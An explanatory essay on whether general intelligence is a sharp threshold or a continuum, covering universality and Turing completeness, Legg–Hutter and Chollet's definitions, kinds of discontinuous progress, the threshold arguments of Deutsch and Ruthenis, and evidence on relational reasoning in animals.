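# Is general intelligence a sharp threshold or a continuum of capabilities?

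## What would it mean for general intelligence to have a threshold?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists first used the term for people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later applied it to machines, and several large companies now name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as their goal. People disagree about whether a system can have this ability in part. Some think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, much as a machine either can run any program or cannot. Others think generality comes in degrees, so any point at which a system is said to acquire it would be arbitrary.

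Whether general intelligence has a sharp threshold matters to anyone who has to judge AI systems in advance. If it does, tests on systems below the threshold may reveal little about systems just above it, whereas on a continuum each generation of systems is probably a fair guide to the next.

### General and universal

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing general intelligence with universality. A system is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can do everything in some class, so a system that can do all but one of those things is not universal. General intelligence, as defined above, requires only breadth, and one system can be slightly broader than another.

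The standard example of universality is the universal Turing machine. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its current internal state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With the right table, the machine is universal, meaning that it can produce the output of any other Turing machine when its tape holds a description of that machine and the machine's input. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. A device with a fixed number of internal states and no tape is not Turing complete. It cannot check whether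 the brackets match in formulas of arbitrary length, because the brackets may be nested more deeply than it can track. With an unlimited tape and suitable rules, it can do this and compute everything else that is computable. Physical computers have finite memory, so they are Turing complete only in the loose sense that time and memory are their only limits.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about which of these properties people have. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called human generality an illusion, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite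 system must specialize to some degree, but held that brains and today's AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if brains are approximately Turing complete, which they think far from obvious, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

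Both sides could be right, since they are mostly describing different things. Hassabis was defending something close to universality, and LeCun was attacking the idea that people do well at a wide range of tasks with the resources they actually have. A definition can also confuse breadth with universality. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies "across any domain of tasks, given sufficient time and information". The words "any" and "sufficient" turn breadth into universality, so general intelligence has a threshold by definition, without any evidence from actual minds.

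### Two graded definitions

Bakshi's wording combines two earlier definitions, and both of those come in degrees. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single scale for people, animals and programs alike. (Despite the title, a system can have more or less of what they measure.) They picture an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The environment sends observations and rewards, and the agent sends back actions. The agent's score is

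$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments μ that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so simple environments count most. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

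For example, suppose the shortest descriptions of three environments take 3, 5 and 10 bits, which gives the environments weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that collects half the reward in the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.078, roughly 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that merely keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. They are less sure about people, whose brains are largely set up to process signals from human sense organs, and they say some learning algorithms might score about as well.

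Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable machines, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. A more basic objection is to weighting by simplicity at all, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects that justification.

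Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. It measures this over a stated range of tasks rather than on a single absolute scale. Skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence on its own, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. The definition also accounts for "generalization difficulty", which is how far the real task departs from the practice. This is the amount of information needed to turn the shortest program that did perfectly in practice into the shortest program that solves the task, as a fraction of the solution's length. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and the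 conversion takes 200 bits, the generalization difficulty is 0.2.

On this definition, general intelligence is "not a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks". Chollet's evidence is that human ability is uneven. People find close to the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They navigate well in two dimensions, much less well in three and hardly at all in four. This is good evidence that human competence has a limited range, but weaker evidence against a threshold in how minds work, because a system can be Turing complete and still be slow and clumsy at almost everything.

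### Three kinds of jump

A graded scale also leaves room for sudden movement along it. Someone who predicts a jump might mean a jump in mechanism (how a system works inside), in capability (what it can do) or in growth rate (how fast it improves). *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the line between capability and growth rate, and points out that very fast progress need involve neither kind of jump. Here are three invented systems, with their scores on some broad test at the end of each year:

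| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | In year 4 its developers replace a store of memorized answers with a general method |
| System B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 30 | 32 | 34 | In year 4 the same method moves to a much larger computer, once |
| System C | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 26 | After year 4 the same method gets a permanently larger research budget |

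System A's mechanism changes abruptly without a noticeable change in its scores. System B's capability jumps once, then improves by two points a year as before. System C's capability never jumps, but its rate of improvement rises from two points a year to five.

Real cases resemble all three. Firearms work on a different principle from crossbows, but the LessWrong essay describes the early arquebus as easier to use and more damaging, yet slower and much less accurate, so the new mechanism brought no clear jump in overall performance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* proposes measuring a jump in capability by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. System B's gain of 16 points in year 4 equals eight years of progress at its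 old pace.

Nuclear fission illustrates a threshold in the growth rate. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that nothing new happens to the atoms when a chain reaction runs away. Adding a little uranium raises the average number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above one. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 if the average is 0.99, but grow to about 21 billion if it is 1.01.

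People often infer one kind of jump from another, but each such inference needs its own argument. If a single simple algorithm underlies intelligence, finding it might bring a large gain in capability all at once. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are still rare. A feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems could greatly speed up progress, but AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even runaway growth would probably stop accelerating once each cycle of the loop could get no shorter.

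### How current AI systems compute

Most of the evidence about machines concerns one design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can draw on information from the positions before it. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. This run through the layers to produce one new token is called a forward pass. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question, and theorists have used this fact to prove limits on what one pass can compute.

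The model can get around some of those limits by writing out intermediate steps. After each forward pass, the model adds the new token to the text, and the next pass processes the extended text. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate tokens a model writes before it answers. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might first write that 17 times 20 is 340, then that 17 times 4 is 68, and then give 408. The written steps serve as memory, a little like the tape of a Turing machine, and a longer chain gives the model more steps of computation.

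A network's expressivity is what it could compute if someone set its weights (the adjustable numbers that fix its behavior) by hand. Learnability concerns what training on a finite set of examples leads it to compute. The two can differ widely, because finitely many examples never settle the rule that produced them. In an example from Legg and Hutter, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule 2k, which continues with 10, and the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which continues with 58. A network may be able to express both rules, and which one it ends up with depends on how it learns. A proof that some transformer is Turing complete is a result about expressivity, whereas general intelligence depends on learning, especially on Chollet's definition.

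### Three views

The threshold view is that general intelligence is all or nothing and that gaining it makes a system different in kind. The physicist David Deutsch holds a version of it, and so does Thane Ruthenis, whose essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares general intelligence with Turing completeness. The view implies a jump in mechanism, and its holders usually expect a jump in capability to follow. They should expect systems below the threshold to fail at problems that require new concepts, however skilled those systems are elsewhere. Once a system crosses the threshold, the same mechanism should work for physics, law and games nobody has played before, so progress should appear in unrelated fields at about the same time.

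A threshold for general intelligence requires a real property behind the scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators do not need to assume such a property. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, with no hidden quantity called intelligence behind it. They add that comparing two models also requires seeing how success declines as tasks get harder, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Neither the average nor that curve can show whether a threshold exists, because both measure performance, not what produces it.

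Someone can accept that general intelligence has a threshold and still think the threshold unimportant. On the low-threshold view, systems pass it easily, and the differences that matter afterwards are differences of degree. The model is ordinary computers. A 1980s home computer and a modern data center can in principle run the same programs, and the differences people care about are in memory, speed and software. People who hold this view expect no second threshold at the human level, and they expect further progress to come from larger memories, better algorithms and accumulated knowledge. If Hassabis is right that brains and AI models are both approximate Turing machines, both have already passed the threshold, and something else must explain the remaining differences between them.

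On the continuum view, general intelligence has no threshold. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) derives this view from Chollet's definition of intelligence: a system that acquires skills more efficiently can acquire a wider range of them, so a more intelligent system is also more general. An argument that Daily Nous describes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* holds that humans plainly have general intelligence, a pocket calculator plainly lacks it, and we can judge new systems without finding an exact boundary between the two. If this view is right, we should expect abilities to arrive at different times, gaps to close unevenly, and informed people to keep disagreeing about when AGI arrived.

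The continuum and low-threshold views make much the same predictions about the future, so evidence from new AI systems will seldom separate them. The threshold view is easier to distinguish from both, but the shape of a progress curve isn't enough to do it. A smooth curve can hide a change of mechanism, as with System A, and a sudden rise can occur without one, as with System B. Finding that a single identifiable change inside a system brought many unrelated abilities would be stronger evidence for a threshold.

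## Why do some people hold that general intelligence is all or nothing?

The fullest arguments for the threshold view come from David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, and Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong. Deutsch made his case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and Ruthenis published his in 2023. Both start from systems in which a small change brought an enormous range of new abilities, and argue that human thought is such a system. They differ sharply over what would happen after a machine crossed the threshold.

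### Jumps to universality

Numerals are Deutsch's simplest example. The oldest way to record a number is to make one mark for each thing counted. Roman numerals save effort with separate symbols for 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, but larger numbers need either new symbols or long strings of the largest old one. Place value needs only ten digits, because a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens, hundreds or something larger. This is how many symbols each system takes, if M (1,000) is the largest Roman numeral:

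| Number | Tally marks | Roman numerals | Place value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 7 (XXXVIII) | 2 |
| 2,026 | 2,026 | 6 (MMXXVI) | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Place value also simplifies arithmetic. Anyone who can add, and who knows the products of single digits and the rule for carrying, can multiply numbers of any length. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality, in which a small reform, often made to solve a narrow problem, produces a system that covers everything of its kind. Alphabets work the same way. A script with one picture per word needs a new picture for every new word, but a few dozen letters can spell any word in a language, including words nobody has coined yet.

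Deutsch's example from computing is the Difference Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century to calculate mathematical tables. The operator programmed it by setting cogs. Babbage realized that punched cards could set the cogs instead, and then that the machine could punch cards for its own later use and choose which card to read next. These additions turned the design for a calculator of tables into the design for a universal computer, the Analytical Engine. Deutsch notes that the Difference Engine was already physically close to a universal computer, though it could compute far less than one. People who hold the threshold view of intelligence expect the same of minds, so a system could be one small change away from general intelligence and show little sign of it.

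Deutsch argues that all jumps to universality happen in digital systems, because only they can correct errors. If 100 people pass on a sound and each makes it 1 percent louder, it ends up 2.7 times as loud. But if the listeners recognize only "loud" and "soft", each can restore the sound to the nearer of the two, so small errors never build up. He thinks this is why languages build words from a limited set of distinct sounds.

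The numeral example is not a clear case of a jump to universality. Tally marks can also represent every whole number, so they are universal too if that is the only criterion. Place value reduced the number of symbols needed to write a million from a million to seven, and that kind of improvement comes in degrees. Alphabets are universal only relative to an agreed set of sounds. English spelling, for instance, has no standard way to write the click consonants of Xhosa. Anyone who claims that minds make the same kind of jump has to specify what class of problems they become able to solve and what resources they need to solve them.

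### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person could come to understand anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can get around it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help, he argues, Rees must mean that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

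The first half of the dilemma depends on the universality of computation. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible because a brain is a physical object and a program can, in principle, emulate any physical process in any desired detail. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) also argues that people can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory, because brains are universal computers too, and that technology can supply both the speed and the memory.

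This argument doesn't yet give a threshold for intelligence. A laptop is a universal computer and explains nothing, so universal hardware can't be what distinguishes people from laptops. Deutsch agrees that the difference lies in the program. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge built in and that the hard part is creating the knowledge needed to program it. Theorems establish the threshold for universal computation, but a threshold for universal explanation needs a separate argument.

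Deutsch bases that argument on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticizing them. Deutsch thinks Bayesian updating isn't enough, because it only adjusts the probabilities of guesses that someone has already made as evidence comes in. He infers that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way.

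Deutsch also argues that any limit set in advance on a creative mind's ideas would sooner or later keep it from solving some problem. He told Pinker that in 1900 nobody would have guessed that uranium could be used to produce plentiful electricity. A machine built that year without the ability to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. That may be true, but it shows only that a limited thinker eventually fails at something. A machine that could think about everything except uranium would still be extraordinarily intelligent, even though it would not be universal.

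Deutsch guesses that the attributes of a universal explainer, such as consciousness, all come in one jump, and he expects AI in the full sense to arrive that way, from something much less powerful. He infers this from a single case, humans, in whom these attributes all seem to have arrived together. He accepts that there might be levels of universality between ordinary programs and universal explainers, or a separate level for one of these attributes, but he knows of no good argument that any of them can exist without the others.

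If the guess is right, improvements below the threshold are not partial progress. In his Oxford Martin School article, Deutsch says that the effort to build AGI had made no progress in six decades, a period in which computers overtook the best human chess players. According to Deutsch, chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's 1948 design by narrowing their search to the most promising moves, which is the opposite of what an AGI would need. He thinks that adding more such functions would never produce generality. On this view, a program that fools a human judge for longer is no closer to being a person.

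### A single mechanism

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis starts with two analogies to make the threshold view plausible. One is Turing completeness, which a system either has or lacks. The other is probability theory, which suggests that some things can be done in only one way. A few reasonable requirements fix its rules, and anyone who breaks those rules can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who believes that rain tomorrow is 60 percent likely and that a dry day is also 60 percent likely should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20, but they pay $1 whatever the weather.

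The probability analogy fits a continuum at least as well as it fits a threshold. There may be only one correct standard, but people approach it by degrees, and someone whose probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 101 percent is nearly right. Deutsch would object to the analogy because he denies that updating probabilities can produce a new idea.

Ruthenis then argues that people can model any system. They do it by grouping details into larger units, as when they treat a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. These units follow different rules from their parts. Knowing grammar is little help in understanding how stories work, and knowing particle physics is little help in catching a ball, yet people learn the rules at every level. If everything in the universe is ultimately a mathematical object, and people can model any mathematical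 object, then they can model any system, though they may need pen and paper.

Ruthenis argues that any other general intelligence would need the same ability. A mind is a small part of the world, so it cannot contain a complete model of it and has to rely on patterns that summarize many details. It cannot know in advance what the next useful pattern will look like, so it has to be able to model anything it might find.

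Ruthenis attributes all this to one mechanism, which he calls a "heuristics generator". It quickly works out good rules of thumb for an unfamiliar environment, without much trial and error. If you had completely forgotten tic-tac-toe, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played an opponent who moves at random, Ruthenis expects you would win easily. You would probably notice from the rules alone that the center square is valuable, before playing even an imaginary game.

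Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 instead relied on procedures learned in training. If you tell a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that the model fills in a ready-made procedure with blanks for a name and a value. This procedure might sit under one for solving equations, which might sit under one for mathematical reasoning in general, with similar trees for philosophy, physics and other subjects. The model could then respond sensibly to almost any request without creating a new procedure, because only training adds those. In psychologists' terms, it would have crystallized intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

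This was a hypothesis about how models work, and Ruthenis had no measurements of their internals to support it. He also concedes that a model is generalizing if it can use any string as a variable, imitate any style and learn any board game. He grants that this might, in the limit, lead to full general intelligence, because there may be only so many different kinds of problem. He objects that this route might be ruinously inefficient. But then the two kinds of system differ in efficiency, which Chollet's definition measures in degrees.

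In the comments below the essay, Ruthenis explains why he thinks the mechanism is all or nothing. He argues that a universally capable system needs a way to build models of arbitrary new things, which requires Turing completeness, and a planner that can use whatever models it builds. He identifies general intelligence with the planner and says that it inherits its all-or-nothing character from Turing completeness, so that a planner either accepts any new concept or does not. That inheritance is doubtful, because one planner might make good use of half the new concepts it received from a Turing-complete modeling system, while another planner attached to the same system might make good use of nearly all of them.

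### Is anything beyond human understanding?

Both arguments depend on people being universal, but brains, like all physical computers, have finite memory. In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch answered that his own computer behaves exactly like a universal Turing machine until it runs out of memory or breaks down.

This is a good answer for computation, but it is less convincing for understanding. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could carry out any program by hand, including one that simulates a physicist, and learn no physics. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions.

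Deutsch would add the extra hardware to the brain itself. He argues that any specialized part of a brain only computes which signals to send, so an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace that part or make up for its absence. A mind extended in this way could perhaps understand anything, but the same reasoning applies to minds Deutsch does not consider universal. He guesses that even an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind, if someone could install it.

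In his interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Deutsch's view by asking whether the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who scored at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey could have created the theory of quantum computing. Patel described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, a problem affecting so many people had to be one of software, meaning what they had learned and wanted to learn. The writer Brett Hall, he said, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to emigrate, soon spoke languages they had never expected to learn. He said that people who cannot read a license are in effect living in another culture, and would have to learn much of ours before they could learn quantum computing.

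Patel countered with studies of identical twins raised apart. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two days, so differences in IQ seem to come from hardware. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat the twins alike because of some shared trait that researchers had not thought to control for.

Patel's literacy figures do not refute Deutsch's claim, because they measure what people can do now and his claim is about what they could learn with enough time and motivation. It is hard to see what evidence would refute it, since Deutsch can blame almost any failure to learn on a lack of motivation or preparation. His defense also complicates judging machines, because if a person who cannot total a deposit slip may still be a universal explainer, then a machine that fails the same test may be one too.

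LeCun challenges Deutsch and Ruthenis on different grounds, claiming that human generality is an illusion. In remarks reported by Fast Company (2025), he argued in December 2025 that people seem general to themselves because they can consider only the problems they can think of, and that there are also "a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". Goldfeder and colleagues call the usual argument for human generality circular, since people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

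An example illustrates their point that a person can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts has to cover about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. For almost every such rule, no description is much shorter than the full list of answers. Even on a high estimate, a human brain has only about 10<sup>15</sup> connections, so it could not store the list.

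The counting argument is a sound argument against universality over all functions, but it doesn't refute Deutsch's or Ruthenis's claim. The rules it relies on have no pattern, so there is nothing in them to explain. Deutsch claims only that people can understand whatever has an explanation, and Ruthenis likewise relies on the world being full of regularities.

Hassabis's reply to LeCun was about the range of things people have learned to do. The Decoder reported that he found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is good evidence of breadth, but it doesn't show that breadth is all or nothing. Nor does Hassabis treat approximate universality as enough for AGI. A month after calling AI models approximate Turing machines, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

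Ruthenis offers some evidence that people have no blind spots. If human minds could represent only a limited range of things, he would expect the world to be full of processes that nobody could make sense of. An octopus, for example, might keep carrying out successful plans whose logic no scientist could work out. One commenter replied that the world was incomprehensible to people at first, and that they gradually came to understand it with the help of language, instruments and accumulated knowledge. What we see fits either account. A blind spot that affected anything we can measure should show up as a mystery that never goes away. Science has many unsolved mysteries, but nobody can tell which, if any, are permanently beyond us.

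Someone can reject universality altogether and still think that a large gap separates people from other animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that people are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively simpler. He points out that no mind could be perfectly general, because of problems like reversing a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program that stores one text and its code can recover that text where a superintelligence would fail. Yudkowsky thinks it is a fallacy to conclude from this that nothing remarkable separates humans from chimpanzees, or that AI could not become much more general in one step.

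He is right that the conclusion does not follow, but a large gap might still contain many intermediate positions. Yudkowsky himself hypothesizes that human generality came from some combination of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and bigger brains, and a system could have some of those without the rest. He also allows that an AI could be more general than a human.

Ruthenis thinks this last disagreement is mostly about words. He imagines an AI that can rewrite its own mental routines, overseen by a second AI whose only job is to delete the first one's routine for writing perfect Python. The pair would be less general than the first AI alone, even though the first AI's core algorithm would be intact. So his threshold applies to an algorithm inside the mind, and the mind's overall abilities can still vary by degrees.

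### A bar that is easy to clear

If intelligence resembles Turing completeness, the threshold may be very low. In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the essayist Gwern catalogues software that turned out to be Turing complete by accident. He argues that almost any sufficiently complex system can be, unless its designers take care to prevent it. Given unlimited memory, a computer needs only one kind of instruction to be Turing complete, such as "subtract this number from that one, and if the result is zero or less, go to the line indicated". To add B to A, it subtracts B from zero, which gives −B, and then subtracts −B from A. Longer sequences of the same instruction can do anything else a computer can do.

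Deutsch argues that people will want AGI because universal machines are cheaper than specialized ones. In the conversation that Walker hosted, he told Pinker that washing machines used to have custom circuits that could do nothing else. They now contain universal computers because programming a general chip became cheaper than designing a special one. Pinker replied that it would be unwise to play video games on a washing machine's chip.

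A commenter on Ruthenis's essay argued that the threshold for general intelligence is low because Turing completeness requires little. If the threshold is in the architecture, combining memory with a simple control system is enough, and computers did that decades ago. If it is in the algorithm, general-purpose methods for learning and planning also exist already. The most general is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings, but the commenter knew of no case in which a practical approximation of it had improved results nearly as much as other changes had. The remaining possibility is the content, the knowledge and techniques that a mind accumulates, which grows piece by piece.

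Ruthenis replied that his algorithm is useful only in a mind that already has a complicated model of the world. It would not have helped the small neural networks of the 1990s, which would have learned narrow tricks instead. If a simple general algorithm worked on its own with few resources, he added, researchers would have found it last century and would now use it for everything from calculators to image recognition. In his view, general intelligence is the algorithm that systematically produces the "other changes" the commenter had in mind.

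The commenter doubted that one simple algorithm was responsible for most of the improvement, which they thought came from the particular things people discover using general strategies like "trial and error" and "the scientific method." The commenter also said that older, hand-written AI did work, producing planning algorithms, proof assistants and computer algebra, each suited to its own kind of problem.

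The history of computing supports the commenter. Engineers crossed the threshold of universality early, with slow machines that had little memory, and almost everything that made computers useful came afterwards. Ruthenis says that both of his analogies involve low thresholds. To set the threshold for intelligence above the models of 2023, he must also claim that the algorithm is hard to find or works only on top of a great deal of learned structure. That could be true, but the analogies don't support it.

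### Sharp thresholds with gradual causes

Another commenter accepted that universality is all or nothing but expected no jump in capability. They suggested that the rules of thumb a network learns might gradually become more complex and more general, and that the network would become universal once they passed a certain level. The commenter thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 had already passed that level.

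A simple sum shows how this could work. Suppose that each new idea leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. A mind that starts with one idea will eventually have

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

ideas, provided *r* is less than 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. This is a real threshold, and yet the numbers rise steeply well before it. If the mind has time for only 100 terms of the sum, the threshold can't be seen at all. The total is then about 63 when *r* is 0.99, exactly 100 when *r* is 1, and about 170 when *r* is 1.01. As with neutrons in a chain reaction, crossing the threshold makes an enormous difference only if the process can run for many more rounds.

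Ruthenis answered that universality would make a mind self-sustaining. Until then, something outside the mind, such as training or trial and error, has to refine its rules of thumb. Afterwards, the mind can keep building new concepts out of its earlier ones. The commenter agreed that this would be a new feedback loop but pointed out that others already exist. For example, AI already helps researchers build better AI. The commenter asked why the new loop should be so much stronger.

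In reply, Ruthenis argued that existing scientific data may already contain enough information to answer many open questions. If so, a mind could make discoveries as fast as it could think, without waiting for experiments. He cited AI systems that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had designed by hand. But those systems learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out by experiment. Their success shows that people can overlook patterns in the data they have, but it is much weaker evidence of how far a mind could get without collecting more. The systems are also narrow, so this kind of discovery does not require general intelligence.

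### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Neither Deutsch nor Ruthenis expects a system's abilities to leap at the moment it becomes general. Deutsch believes that our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years while almost nothing changed, because their cultures suppressed innovation. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* includes a similar caveat. When the general mechanism first forms, it may have little computing power. The system may seldom use it, older habits may override it, or the system may not yet direct it well. The jump in mechanism would then come before the jump in capability, and in between there would be a "weak" AGI that behaved much like the systems before it.

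Ruthenis does not expect this stage to last long in AI. Today's language models use far more computing power than he thinks general intelligence requires. If training ever produced the general mechanism in a model of that size, it might dominate within a few training steps. He compares this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to perform well on a task after its internal machinery has been forming for some time.

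The caveat makes the view hard to test. One experiment Ruthenis discusses in the comments is to train a model on everything people knew up to a certain date and see whether it can make the discoveries that came next. If those discoveries span a short period, the model might succeed by combining known ideas from distant fields, which is easier for a model that has read everything than for any human specialist. If they span a long period, say from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, and so would a weak AGI. Ruthenis thinks there may be a suitable period in between but doubts that anyone would know how to choose it. A commenter suggested removing a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that led people to develop that field.

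Deutsch and Ruthenis disagree about what a fully general machine could do. Deutsch thinks AGIs would be people, able to understand the same things humans can, and that they might be dangerous in the way humans are. He told Pinker that runaway self-improvement was among the least plausible parts of the usual disaster scenario, because better hardware requires experiments, which take time. Ruthenis expects the first mature AGI to be significantly smarter than humans, and expects safety methods developed on earlier systems to fail when it arrives. He argues that to catch the change in time, developers would need to detect the new mechanism inside the network while it was still weak, using tools they did not have in 2023.

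## Was there a jump between other animals and humans?

Humans are the only species that everyone agrees has general intelligence, which is why Deutsch and Ruthenis both argue from the human case. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only a few million years ago but have since achieved vastly different things. If a sudden change in how brains work explains this difference, it is the best evidence for the threshold view. But a large difference between two living species doesn't mean the change was sudden, and Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind.

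### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that many animals notice perceptible relations, such as two objects looking alike, but hold that only humans compare relations that have nothing visible in common. For example, even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

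The usual test for animals is a matching game. An animal shown the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one shown EF has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more items in each display. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of "same" or "different", just by estimating how varied the first display is and picking the one with similar variety.

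An experiment with two baboons and two people supports them. All four learned to match arrays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons did too when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different. Entropy, a measure of variety in bits, explains why. Identical icons have zero entropy however many there are. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 16), but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero.

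Baboons in another study had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge with 80 percent accuracy whether two new objects belonged to the same category. An animal with a general idea of sameness should have needed far fewer.

The best evidence of analogy in an animal comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah, who judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has replicated this result. In later tests with geometric shapes, Sarah tracked how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of color and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

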